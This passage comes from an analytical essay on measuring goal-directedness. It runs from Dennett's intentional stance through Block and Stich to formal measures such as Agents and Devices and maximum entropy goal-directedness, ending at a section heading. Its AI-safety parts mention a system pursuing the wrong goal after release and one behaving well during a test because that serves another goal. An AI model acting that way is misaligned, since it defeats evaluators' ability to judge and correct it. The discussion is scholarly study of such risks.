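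In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers such a test. He prints six pictures of 900 black or white dots each, all produced by a program that prints five black bars and adds varying amounts of random error. Sending one bit per dot, 900 bits in all, transmits any such picture exactly. Dennett counts a pattern as real if the picture has a description shorter than this, whether or not anyone has found it. He bases this on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one with no description shorter than itself.

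One way to shorten the description is to say "five bars, except for these dots" and list the exceptions. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits. The table shows how many bits it takes to list the exceptions at several error rates, leaving out the short description of the bars.

| Share of dots that are wrong | Listing each wrong dot | Best code for the errors | Sending every dot |
|---|---|---|---|
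| 1% | 90 bits | 73 bits | 900 bits |
| 10% | 900 bits | 422 bits | 900 bits |
| 25% | 2,250 bits | 730 bits | 900 bits |
| 50% | 4,500 bits | 900 bits | 900 bits |

When a quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list of errors is much longer than the raw picture, although anyone can still see the bars. The test therefore has to use an efficient code. The average number of bits this code needs per dot equals the average log-score loss of a forecaster who gives each dot a 0.75 probability of following the bars. This is 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip, so the length saved equals the improvement in prediction. When half the dots are wrong, the saving disappears, and Dennett concludes that no discernible pattern is left, even though the program began with bars.

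Because of this link between short descriptions and good predictions, one could hope to turn Dennett's account of goals into a calculation. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) follows the same mathematics from Chaitin's idea to Bayesian inference and to theories that the brain works by making predictions.

Dennett moves from dots to goals using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off in steps. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, comes on or stays on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly from the physical stance. But one can also build a general-purpose computer out of the shapes that move about the grid, which could play chess against itself. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine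 containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells.

Someone who realised that the grid was playing chess could guess the next move in his head, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The guess might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break it. The example answers the Martian objection better than the stockbroker does, because here we have perfect physical knowledge ourselves and the shorter description still exists.

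Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on a simple pattern and puts up with many errors, while Brown bets on a more complicated one and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, and both get rich. Dennett says that both patterns are real and that there may be no fact about which is right. Observers can choose which pattern to use, but they cannot profit from one that doesn't help them predict. This constrains observers more than Rosenblueth and colleagues did in 1943, when they called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal.

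Dennett calls this position mild realism. Fodor also required a matching pattern of structures in the brain. Richard Rorty thought the pattern in behaviour existed only for the observer, and Paul Churchland denied that there are beliefs at all. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody can touch but physicists have good reason to use. He contrasts these with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no use.

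The test in *Real Patterns* does not exclude the lectern. If we record once a second for an hour whether the lectern has moved, we get 3,600 bits. "It wants to stay where it is" takes only a few hundred, so the lectern's desire counts as a real pattern. But "it stays where it is" is even shorter and predicts just as much. To exclude the lectern, we have to compare the description that mentions a goal with the best description that does not, as well as with the raw data. We need the same comparison for a ball in a bowl, because a simple equation already compresses its path. Dennett's 1981 remark about the lectern suggests this comparison, and his 1991 definition removes the dependence on what observers happen to know, but he does not combine the two into a single test.

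### The right behaviour from the wrong insides

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation without any intelligence. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any clever pun it makes came from one of its programmers.

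Block argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine is just as much of a problem for the argument in *True Believers*. We could predict its replies by asking what Aunt Bertha would believe and want, so by that argument it should count as a believer.

An argument in *True Believers* can be used to answer Block, although the paper does not discuss his machine. Dennett argues that his test severely limits what can be inside a believer, because a modest increase in what a system has to cope with can make its design many times more complex. Block's machine illustrates this growth. If the questioner makes 30 remarks in the hour and has only a thousand to choose from each time, the list must cover 10⁹⁰ conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything we meet that converses like Aunt Bertha must therefore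 work in some other way.

This is a good reason to infer something about a system's insides from its behaviour, but a weaker defence of the claim that predictability is *all there is* to having beliefs, because that claim also covers machines nobody could build. A defender might add that the machine would run out of replies after sixty minutes. Block replies that the programmers could make a longer list for a longer test. He also argues that a robot with a finite range of possible sensations could have a list covering everything it might meet in a given period. If that period is a whole lifetime, no test will reveal that the robot is using a list.

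Block's conclusion is fairly modest, though, because he accepts that Martians who think quite differently from us could be intelligent, and rules out only machines whose performance echoes somebody else's intelligence. Dennett could add a similar exception, but then predictability would no longer be his only criterion. For goals, the problem also arises in machines that are easy to build, such as the two noughts-and-crosses programs that Shah compared, one of which only looked up its moves.

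### Believers who are not rational

The philosopher Stephen Stich raised a different objection, that people have irrational beliefs. He summarizes Dennett as saying that an object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict it "by assuming that it will behave rationally" (quoted in Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*). If having beliefs amounts to being predictable in this way, it is unclear how anyone could have irrational ones.

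Dennett predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He allows for a few who mishear, are being difficult or make a slip of the tongue. Suppose one mathematician hears the question correctly and wants to get it right, but says thirty-six and sticks to it. Her other beliefs about arithmetic imply thirty-five, so a perfectly rational agent could not hold all these beliefs together, yet most people would just say she had made a mistake.

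In 1971, Dennett answered that there is no coherent way to describe such a case in terms of belief. He also refused to build a permitted level of error into the theory. If a population of poor chess players unknowingly makes an average of three illegal moves per game, they are playing chess badly, not playing a different game that allows three illegal moves. To predict what they actually do with the pieces, we have to stop talking about chess moves. Similarly, we have to move to the design stance to predict departures from rationality. By 1981, he was saying that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes, although it is an objective fact that interpretation breaks down there.

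This works for an isolated slip, but less well for errors that follow a pattern. Suppose a woman always underestimates how long a job will take. Her friends predict her behavior very well by assuming that she wants to be on time but is too optimistic. They still explain her behavior by her beliefs and desires, and they know nothing about the design of her brain.

*Real Patterns* suggests a better reply to Stich. Like Jones, we can predict that the woman will be on time and treat her lateness as noise, or, like Brown, we can include her optimism in the description and make fewer wrong predictions. Both descriptions use beliefs and desires. But an interpreter who can attribute any mistake to an agent can make any goal fit any behaviour. The mouse that runs from the cheese might want the cheese and always be mistaken about where it is. The only protection against this is that each added mistake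 makes the description longer, so it has to improve the predictions enough to justify the extra length.

### What Dennett took from cybernetics

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who attacked the cyberneticians) argued that we explain purposive behaviour by saying it happened because some end required it. He thought a purely mechanical explanation would compete with this one. Dennett took up Taylor's argument in his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969). He held that we can ascribe content to brain events according to the stimulation that produces them and the appropriate behaviour they lead to, and that natural selection explains why the two fit. On that view, a mechanism can support an explanation by purpose. The three stances of 1971 express the same idea, since the opponent's and the repairman's explanations of the chess computer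 can both be right.

*Intentional Systems* also contains a warning that applies to cybernetics, though it doesn't name the cyberneticians. Anyone who calls an event in a brain or machine a signal, a message or a command takes out what Dennett calls a "loan of intelligence", because a signal is useless without something to read it. To repay the loan, the theorist has to find a mechanism that does the reading without being intelligent itself. This is easy for a simple thermostat, where a bending metal strip does the reading. It is much harder for a cat waiting at an empty mousehole, because there is no mouse to produce the signal that the 1943 account requires.

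Dennett therefore uses negative feedback to explain how a simple system can behave as if it had a goal, but not to define having one. He insists that the goals of a goal-directed computer must be specified in the same terms as desires, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined a goal as a physical relation to some object or event. In *True Believers*, he also allows that an electrician can take the intentional stance toward lightning, treating it as "wanting" the best path to the ground, even though the strategy works there for the wrong reasons.

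Dennett's criticism of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner shows how close his account can be to the cyberneticians'. Suppose someone trains a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch further away. Dennett says that if the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would poke its nose into the air. We expect it to take a fifth step instead. The cyberneticians would have expected this too, because the distance to the bar is not yet zero. For Dennett, the mouse takes the step because it wants food and believes that the bar will provide it. His explanation still works if the experimenter has emptied the food dispenser, since beliefs can be false. It also solves the puzzle of the cat at the empty hole, which believes there is a mouse inside.

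Dennett and the cyberneticians both use the thermostat as an example and are willing to talk about goals in machines, but Dennett's texts of 1971 and 1981 contain no sign that he took his view from them. He attributes goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior, whereas the cyberneticians had based the attribution on feedback.

### Predictions in new situations

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on an online forum, applies Dennett's view to AI safety. It proposes that people stop arguing about whether an AI system *is* an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given what they know about it. Rohin Shah mostly agreed, but commented that this leaves a gap in the argument that AI is dangerous. According to that argument, a system may do something new and disastrous after its release because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If having a goal only means that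 the intentional stance predicts the system well, the evidence for a goal comes from situations people have already observed, and none of those involved human extinction. Shah asked why the predictions should still hold in a situation that did. He thought the answer had to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside or what its training tends to produce.

One reply was that we can require the interpretation to predict the system's behavior in new situations as well as old ones. The respondent accepted that this takes further assumptions about how the system works, but saw them as adding to Dennett's account of agency rather than replacing it.

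Shah's objection is consistent with Dennett's 1971 claim that a successful prediction from the intentional stance does not confirm any particular picture of a system's design. Dennett relied on natural selection to explain why such predictions keep working for animals, but he claimed only that selection fits animals to the more common events in their environment. His example of a newly hatched duckling, which follows the first moving thing it sees, shows what can happen when events are less common. In an ordinary nest the first moving thing is its mother, so "it wants to stay near its mother" and "it follows whatever moved first" predict the same behaviour. We cannot learn from watching ordinary broods which of the two will hold when the first thing to move past the nest is a dog.

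## Measures that score how well a goal predicts behaviour

Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour requires specifying how probable each action would be if the system had that goal. Methods for doing this came from two lines of research with other purposes.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program to choose actions that earn as much numerical reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked which rewards would make observed behaviour optimal. There are always many answers, since a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) assumes only that people plan approximately rationally, given their beliefs. Each possible goal then gives every action a probability, and Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to infer the goal from the actions. Suppose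 a dog wants either its bowl or its basket, and at each fork takes the path towards the one it wants with probability 0.8. If it takes the path to the bowl at three forks in a row, the probability of those turns is 0.512 if it wants the bowl and 0.008 if it wants the basket. The ratio of these two *likelihoods*, 64 to 1, measures how strongly the three turns favour the bowl. An earlier model by the same researchers, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), also used the inferred goal to predict what an agent would do in new situations.

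Both methods assume that there is a goal and infer which one it is, so they would assign a most probable goal even to a falling stone.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues point out that inferring a system's goals does not tell us whether to treat it as having goals in the first place. *Agents and Devices* therefore compares explanations that use a goal with explanations that don't. A *device* hypothesis directly gives the probability of each output, given the system's inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* hypothesis gives a utility function, and we predict the outputs by working out which ones would maximise it.

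Nobody gets to pick the best hypothesis on either side after seeing the behaviour. Each side is a *mixture*, a large set of hypotheses with weights fixed in advance, and its prediction is the weighted average of theirs. Hypotheses that predict well gain weight as the record grows. Let *D* be the probability that the device mixture gives to the whole record, and *A* the probability that the agent mixture gives to it. Orseau and colleagues start with equal odds on the two mixtures, so Bayes' rule reduces to

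probability that the system is an agent = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*).

This is the comparison with goal-free descriptions that Dennett's lectern called for.

The agents in the mixture are only nearly optimal. With probability 1 − ε an agent takes one of the best available actions, choosing evenly if there are several, and with probability ε it takes one of the others at random. An observer does not know ε, so the formula averages over all values from 0 to 1. This averaging adds little to the loss. If an agent makes twenty moves in a row that are each the only best move out of four, the formula gives them a probability of 1/21, which is a loss of 3.0 nats. Not knowing which of four goals the agent has adds at most another 1.4 nats. Guessing all twenty moves at random would give a loss of 27.7 nats.

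In principle, the mixtures could contain every hypothesis that a computer can run, with the weight halved for each extra bit of length. Orseau and colleagues recognise a difficulty with this. One general program can take any utility function and compute what the agent would do, and that program is itself a device. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, however long the record. They suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But agents' planning would not be penalised, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function.

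### Results in the grid world

The experiments use much smaller mixtures. The experimenters choose the path of a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device hypothesis may use only the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move. These inputs have 24 possible combinations, which allow nearly 300 trillion fixed rules. There are four agent hypotheses, one for each balloon. The table gives the negative log likelihood in nats, so a lower number means a better prediction.

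| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
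| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The difference between the two columns gives the odds. For the straight run it is 6.85 nats, or about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. For the circles it is 19.47 nats, nearly 300 million to 1 in favour of a device. (For the wall-follower, the paper also prints a posterior figure of 17.24 nats, although its own likelihoods imply 25.46. The device wins easily on either.)

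The probabilities can mislead when neither explanation works, as in the random walk. They come out at 0.92 for a device and 0.08 for an agent, but a forecaster who gave each direction a probability of one quarter would lose only 138.6 nats over 100 steps, less than either mixture. The device's probability is high only because the two probabilities have to add up to one. Adding a third mixture for pure chance would fix this.

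In the fifth row, the agent hypothesis beats the device hypothesis only if the agent can switch goals. Baker and colleagues had observed that people often do this on the way, so Orseau and colleagues gave the agent a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) of switching at step *t*. Without this allowance, the agent figure is 92.14 and the device hypothesis scores better. The allowance does not let the agent hypothesis fit any behaviour, because each switch adds several nats to the figure while guessing a step at random adds only 1.4, so an agent that switched at every step would predict worse than chance.

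### Objections to the agent mixture

Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one might well say the triangle wants to avoid the walls it follows, but reply that its behaviour no longer looks like agency once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". However, avoiding walls was not among the four goals. The figure of 45.55 is for the hypothesis that the triangle wants a balloon, which nobody would have proposed. One reviewer of the paper made the more general criticism that the experiments work because the experimenters picked the goals by hand, and that the method has no practical way to search for others.

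A wider search would find spurious goals. If it allows utility functions that reward exactly the squares the triangle visited, one of them will fit any path. The penalty on length should discourage such functions, but the reviewer found it arbitrary, since nothing explains why it should be doubled rather than tripled, and it also counts against real goals that take many words to describe. This criticism seems right.

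In this model, a goal that gives the same reward everywhere predicts behaviour no better than guessing. It makes every action optimal, and the agents choose evenly among equally good actions, so each of the four directions has a probability of one quarter. The reviewer's further objection, that such a trivial goal should "explain" any behaviour perfectly, therefore fails.

A more serious complaint is that the ε model treats all errors alike. It assigns a slightly inferior chess move the same probability as giving away the queen. An average player facing a grandmaster is plainly trying to win, and Dennett would use what the player sees and believes to predict his moves, including the traps he is likely to overlook. The general theory in *Agents and Devices* does let an agent be uncertain about its surroundings and learn, but in the grid experiments the agent knows the map under every agent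 hypothesis.

Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance and present devices as the counterpart of the physical stance. The reviewer thought devices were closer to the design stance, and the experiments support this, because "turn right at a wall" is the kind of rule a designer writes and involves no physics. The mislabelling does little harm to the measure, because Dennett's chess player gave up on the design stance when the program was too complex to follow, and comparing agent with device captures that reason well. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network from the Go program AlphaGo that can play strongly without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

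### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how goal-directed a system is, rather than classifying it as an agent or a device. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), starts with a causal model of the situation. For the mouse between two cells, the model's three variables are where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. The observer chooses which variables to treat as decisions and proposes a utility function over others.

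1. Find every average utility that some policy could attain. With +1 for cheese and −1 for none, the mouse can average anything from −1 to +1.
2. For each of these values, find the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible, that is, has the highest *entropy*. This is what to expect from an agent of that competence if we assume nothing else about it.
3. Among these policies, take the one that best predicts the actual behaviour, judged by its average log-probability.
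4. Subtract the score of a forecaster who considers every action equally likely.

Take the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For a single decision, the policies in step 2 all make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × utility), where β stands for competence. The chance of going to the cheese is then

e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β).

Setting β to the natural logarithm of 2 gives a forecast of 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8, which exactly matches the mouse's behaviour. This forecast has an average log score of −0.50, and the coin-flip forecast has −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best β is infinite, the forecast is certain and correct, and MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

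When there are more than two actions, β handles mistakes better than ε because the model makes serious mistakes less likely than minor ones. The chess player is now less likely to give away his queen than to choose the second-best move. The model still can't represent a tendency to overlook particular kinds of move, because one mistake is likelier than another only if it is less serious.

For a series of decisions, the algorithm starts from the last one and works backwards. The value of each action includes the utility expected from later decisions, assuming the agent keeps choosing with the same β. The algorithm then compares the average utility of this model agent with that of the real system. It raises β if the real system does better and lowers β if it does worse, until the two averages are equal. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so this procedure finds the β that predicts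 best.

Fitting β also removes a dependence on the units of utility that affected the method MacDermott and colleagues adapted. If β is fixed at 1, the mouse that always gets the cheese has a log score of −0.13. Doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 improves the score to −0.018, although the mouse and its preference are the same. For the mouse that succeeds eight times in ten, the same change worsens the score from −0.53 to −0.82. With MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged.

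### What the propositions guarantee

MacDermott and colleagues prove three basic properties of MEG. First, multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. This follows because the same policies attain the same utilities in the new units, so step 2 yields the same set of policies.

Pursuing a goal and avoiding it get equal scores because the multiplier may be negative. Multiplying the utility function by −1 turns a preference for cheese into an aversion to it, and β changes sign to compensate. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on the score of systems that do worse than random. This would remove the tie, but the proposition would then hold only for positive multipliers.

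Under the second proposition, MEG is never below zero and never exceeds the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. The lower bound holds because the random policy is always among the candidates in step 2 and scores the same as the baseline. The upper bound holds because no log-probability is above zero. A system reaches the maximum if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. If two routes to the cheese are equally short, the model has to split its probability between them, and even a mouse that always takes a shortest route scores 0.69 nats below the maximum at the decision where the routes diverge. The maximum also grows with the number of decisions. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over pure chance, and a longer task gives more opportunity to collect evidence. A robot's score over a hundred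 decisions therefore can't be compared directly with a mouse's score for one.

According to the third proposition, MEG is zero for any utility function that the system's decisions cannot affect. Every policy then has the same average utility, so step 2 leaves only the most random policy, which cannot predict behaviour better than the baseline.

The observer often does not know the system's goal. She can then take the highest score over a class of utility functions, or over every utility function of some chosen *target variables*. In the mouse and cheese example, she needs to try only three functions because of the first proposition: cheese is better, cheese is worse, or it makes no difference.

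A further theorem concerns means and ends. Suppose a commuter wants to be at work on time, and her decisions affect this only through which train she catches. Her score towards trains must then be at least as high as her score towards punctuality. The proof gives each train a utility equal to the average utility of what follows from catching it, so every policy does exactly as well by the new utility function as by the old one. MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent that is goal-directed towards what happens next week must also be goal-directed towards what happens tomorrow, so an observer need not look far into the future to find evidence of a goal. However, the observer cannot tell from a high score whether she has found the end or only the means.

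### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them, and with probability 0.3 the wind carries the agent one square further up than its move would. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10, and any other square −1. They calculated MEG with this utility function, then again with an unknown one, training a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

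In one experiment the agent took the best action except for a share ε of random moves.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The scores fall almost to zero as the behaviour becomes random, as they should. The gap between the columns is more surprising, because at ε = 0.1 the agent pursues the known goal nine times in ten, yet some other utility function predicts its behaviour more than ten times as well. An optimal agent with a single goal square scored 37.8 in the other experiment, so a few random slips seem to lower the score by over nine-tenths. This is probably because a random slip is as likely to take the agent over the cliff as anywhere else. A competent agent in the β model would hardly ever go over the cliff, so β has to be lower for every decision. If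 so, MEG can seriously underrate a system that pursues a goal but sometimes acts at random.

In the other experiment, the agent was always optimal, and MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

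They say the first column falls because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies do well. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power gives a lower score for hitting a larger target. The second column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true one does.

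The figures fit this account less well than the paper's summary suggests. The known-utility score rises again between three squares and four, which cannot be noise because the calculation involves no chance. With one goal square, the unknown-utility score is also lower than the known one, which should be impossible if the network can represent the true function. MacDermott and colleagues warn, however, that the network's search may not find the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.

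### What the score depends on

The most important limit that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge is that the score depends on the choice of variables. If the system's own actions count as targets, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because one can say it wants to do exactly what it does. They therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Orseau and colleagues tried to control such spurious goals by penalising long utility functions, while MacDermott and colleagues leave the actions out of the targets.

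This does not exclude every goal we would want to exclude. Suppose a walker keeps circling a block of four squares in open space. A utility function that rewards those squares predicts that the walker will stay on them, but not in which direction it will circle. That narrows four options to two at each step, which earns 0.69 of a possible 1.39 nats. MEG therefore gives the walker half the maximum goal-directedness, whereas the grid-world comparison gave odds of hundreds of millions to one that a circling triangle was a device. The measures disagree because MEG compares the goal with random choice, while *Agents and Devices* compares it with a simple rule. On this point, *Agents and Devices* is closer to what the lectern example requires.

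An observer can also leave out a variable that matters. A robot that fetches whatever its owner asks for may bring tea as often as coffee, and will seem to have neither as a goal unless the observer includes the owner's request among the targets. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a system isn't goal-directed.

MEG averages over the situations a system actually meets, so two policies that differ only in their move from the starting square can get completely different scores if that move sends them to different parts of the grid. A record of past behaviour is not enough to compute MEG, because the algorithm has to run other policies in the same environment. In large environments, the calculation may be unmanageable.

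### What the measures take from Dennett

Both measures openly draw on Dennett. Orseau and colleagues take their three informal examples (a stone, a thermostat and a computer that plays games) from an essay he published in 2009. MacDermott and colleagues cite his book *The Intentional Stance* and say their method was inspired by an earlier one by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which also drew on Dennett. Neither paper cites Rosenblueth, Wiener or Sommerhoff, so there is no sign that either measure draws on cybernetics.

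The mathematics of these measures comes from other work. *Agents and Devices* combines Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. MEG adapts Brian Ziebart's work on inverse reinforcement learning, which rests on the physicist Edwin Jaynes's 1957 principle of choosing the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know.

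The link between Dennett and inverse planning is looser. Liu and Spelke (2016), who study how infants understand other people's actions, cite Dennett alongside Baker and colleagues for the idea that agents maximise rewards and minimise costs, given their beliefs. This is evidence that later psychologists found the same idea in both, but not that one took it from the other. Their aims also differ, because Baker and colleagues model how people work out each other's goals, and that model could be correct even if Dennett were wrong about what it is to have a goal.

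### Is the score in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue partly from counterexamples, most of them to maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

In the first example, a mouse that may be looking for cheese wanders about a grid that contains none. All strategies do equally well, so random wandering is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that any agent counts as directed towards anything it cannot influence. But by the third proposition, the mouse's MEG is zero. They answer in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This reply fails because MEG is measured in nats, not as a percentage of the maximum, and a score of zero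 nats means that the cheese hypothesis predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance.

The example also shows that MEG can be too strict, although Rajcic and Søgaard thought it too permissive. A hungry mouse that searches an empty grid corner by corner surely wants cheese, just as the cat at the empty hole wanted a mouse, but it scores zero because MEG calculates the value of each move from the actual state of the world. Dennett would have calculated it from what the mouse believes.

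Next they replace the mouse with a stone that cannot move, and accept that the third proposition may cover this case. Then they replace the cheese with a black hole, into which the mouse falls whichever way it goes. They doubt that the proposition covers this case, since one could model the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility. But the definition still gives a score of zero, because all policies have the same average utility and the random one is therefore the only candidate.

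Their questions about detail are harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein in it, legal ownership of it, or just to stop being hungry? MEG gives the same score to any two goals that predict the same moves in the situations tested. An experimenter can often distinguish two particular goals by changing the situation, for example by putting out cream cheese, as with the torpedo that might have been following the ship or only its noise. But each experiment settles only one such question, and there are always more to test.

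In the last example, two mice look for the same cheese, and each watches the other's decision while making its own. The arrows of the causal model then form a loop, which this kind of model does not allow. Game theory offers solutions, but they require further assumptions about the players, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Part of the difficulty comes from how Rajcic and Søgaard set up the case, because neither mouse can respond to a choice that the other has not yet made. If each reacts to what the other did a moment ago, the loop becomes an ordinary sequence, and we can score one mouse by treating the other as part of its environment. But the score holds only while the second mouse keeps its habits, since a change such as learning to bluff would put the first mouse in a new environment.

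A general argument underlies the examples. On Dennett's view, several interpretations of a system may be equally good, so, according to Rajcic and Søgaard, a measure that follows Dennett can show only a relation between the system and the framework used to model it. They do not call such measures useless, and ask mainly that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would prefer to observe how goal-directed behaviour arises in multi-agent simulations.

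*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, briefly answers this kind of worry by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Dennett could have said the same, since he held that people choose whether to try the intentional stance but not whether it succeeds. Once two observers agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the situations, they will both get 0.19 nats for the mouse. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency in general depends on a frame of reference. This need not make agency subjective, since speed also depends on a frame of reference and people measure it without difficulty.

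A physicist who knows a train's speed relative to the ground can calculate its speed relative to another train, but nobody has a comparable rule for converting a MEG score from one set of variables to another. The theorem about means and ends provides only an inequality, and only in a special case. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that a statement of how goal-directed a system is has no definite meaning unless it specifies the variables, but this conclusion is weaker than the one in their title.

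### Looking inside the system

MacDermott and colleagues themselves thought that examining a system's internal workings might eventually work better than watching its behaviour. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera moved away from fitting goals one by one. They trained 50 policies for a taxi-driving game on sparse rewards, which are zero in nearly every state, and 50 on ordinary random rewards. They then trained a classifier that could tell the two groups apart. Since both groups had learned to pursue a reward, the experiment tested whether the classifier could detect a *sparse* reward, not whether it could tell a system with a goal from one without.

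Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of this approach as well. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and gave their raw weights to another classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. But as they also point out, networks can do the same task with very different weights, so the failure may show only that raw weights are the wrong thing to examine.

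In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked instead at a network's activity while it worked. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares towards a goal square. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

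With the door removed and the key left in place, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Neither ε nor β would predict these mistakes from the goal of reaching the square. A utility function with a small bonus for the key would predict them, but it is not obvious that the model wanted the key. It may have assumed that a key opens something.

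Arghal and colleagues studied how the model represented the grid by training *probes*, small classifiers that extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. The map gives some evidence about the model's beliefs, which MEG leaves out. If the map puts the goal in slightly the wrong place, a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the map, and can be attributed to a mistaken belief rather than a lack of purpose.

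They also give two reasons why behaviour alone can mislead. A system may fail because it lacks the ability, or behave well during a test because that serves some other goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) adds that outside constraints can stop a system from doing what it otherwise would.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the mathematical form of this difficulty. Without further assumptions, a system's behaviour does not determine both its goal and its beliefs about the world, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Levine's example of a false belief is a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a motorway as the customer's address. A drone with an accurate map and the goal of causing accidents could behave the same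 way.

If we already know an agent's goal, we can infer its model of the world from its choices. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that shows this for agents that choose well under a wide range of changes to their environment. Suppose an agent that wants to cure a patient chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter gradually raises the probability of that condition until the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent must rate the two treatments as equally good, which gives an equation for the effects it expects them to have. Repeating this for other variables recovers an approximate causal model of everything that matters to the goal, or an exact one if the agent always makes the best available choice. The proof covers only decisions that do not alter those variables.

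MEG instead assumes that the agent's picture of the world is correct and scores how well the goal predicts its behaviour, so it would give the drone with the bad map a low score for the goal of delivering pizza.

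## What each family kept and lost, tested on the same cases

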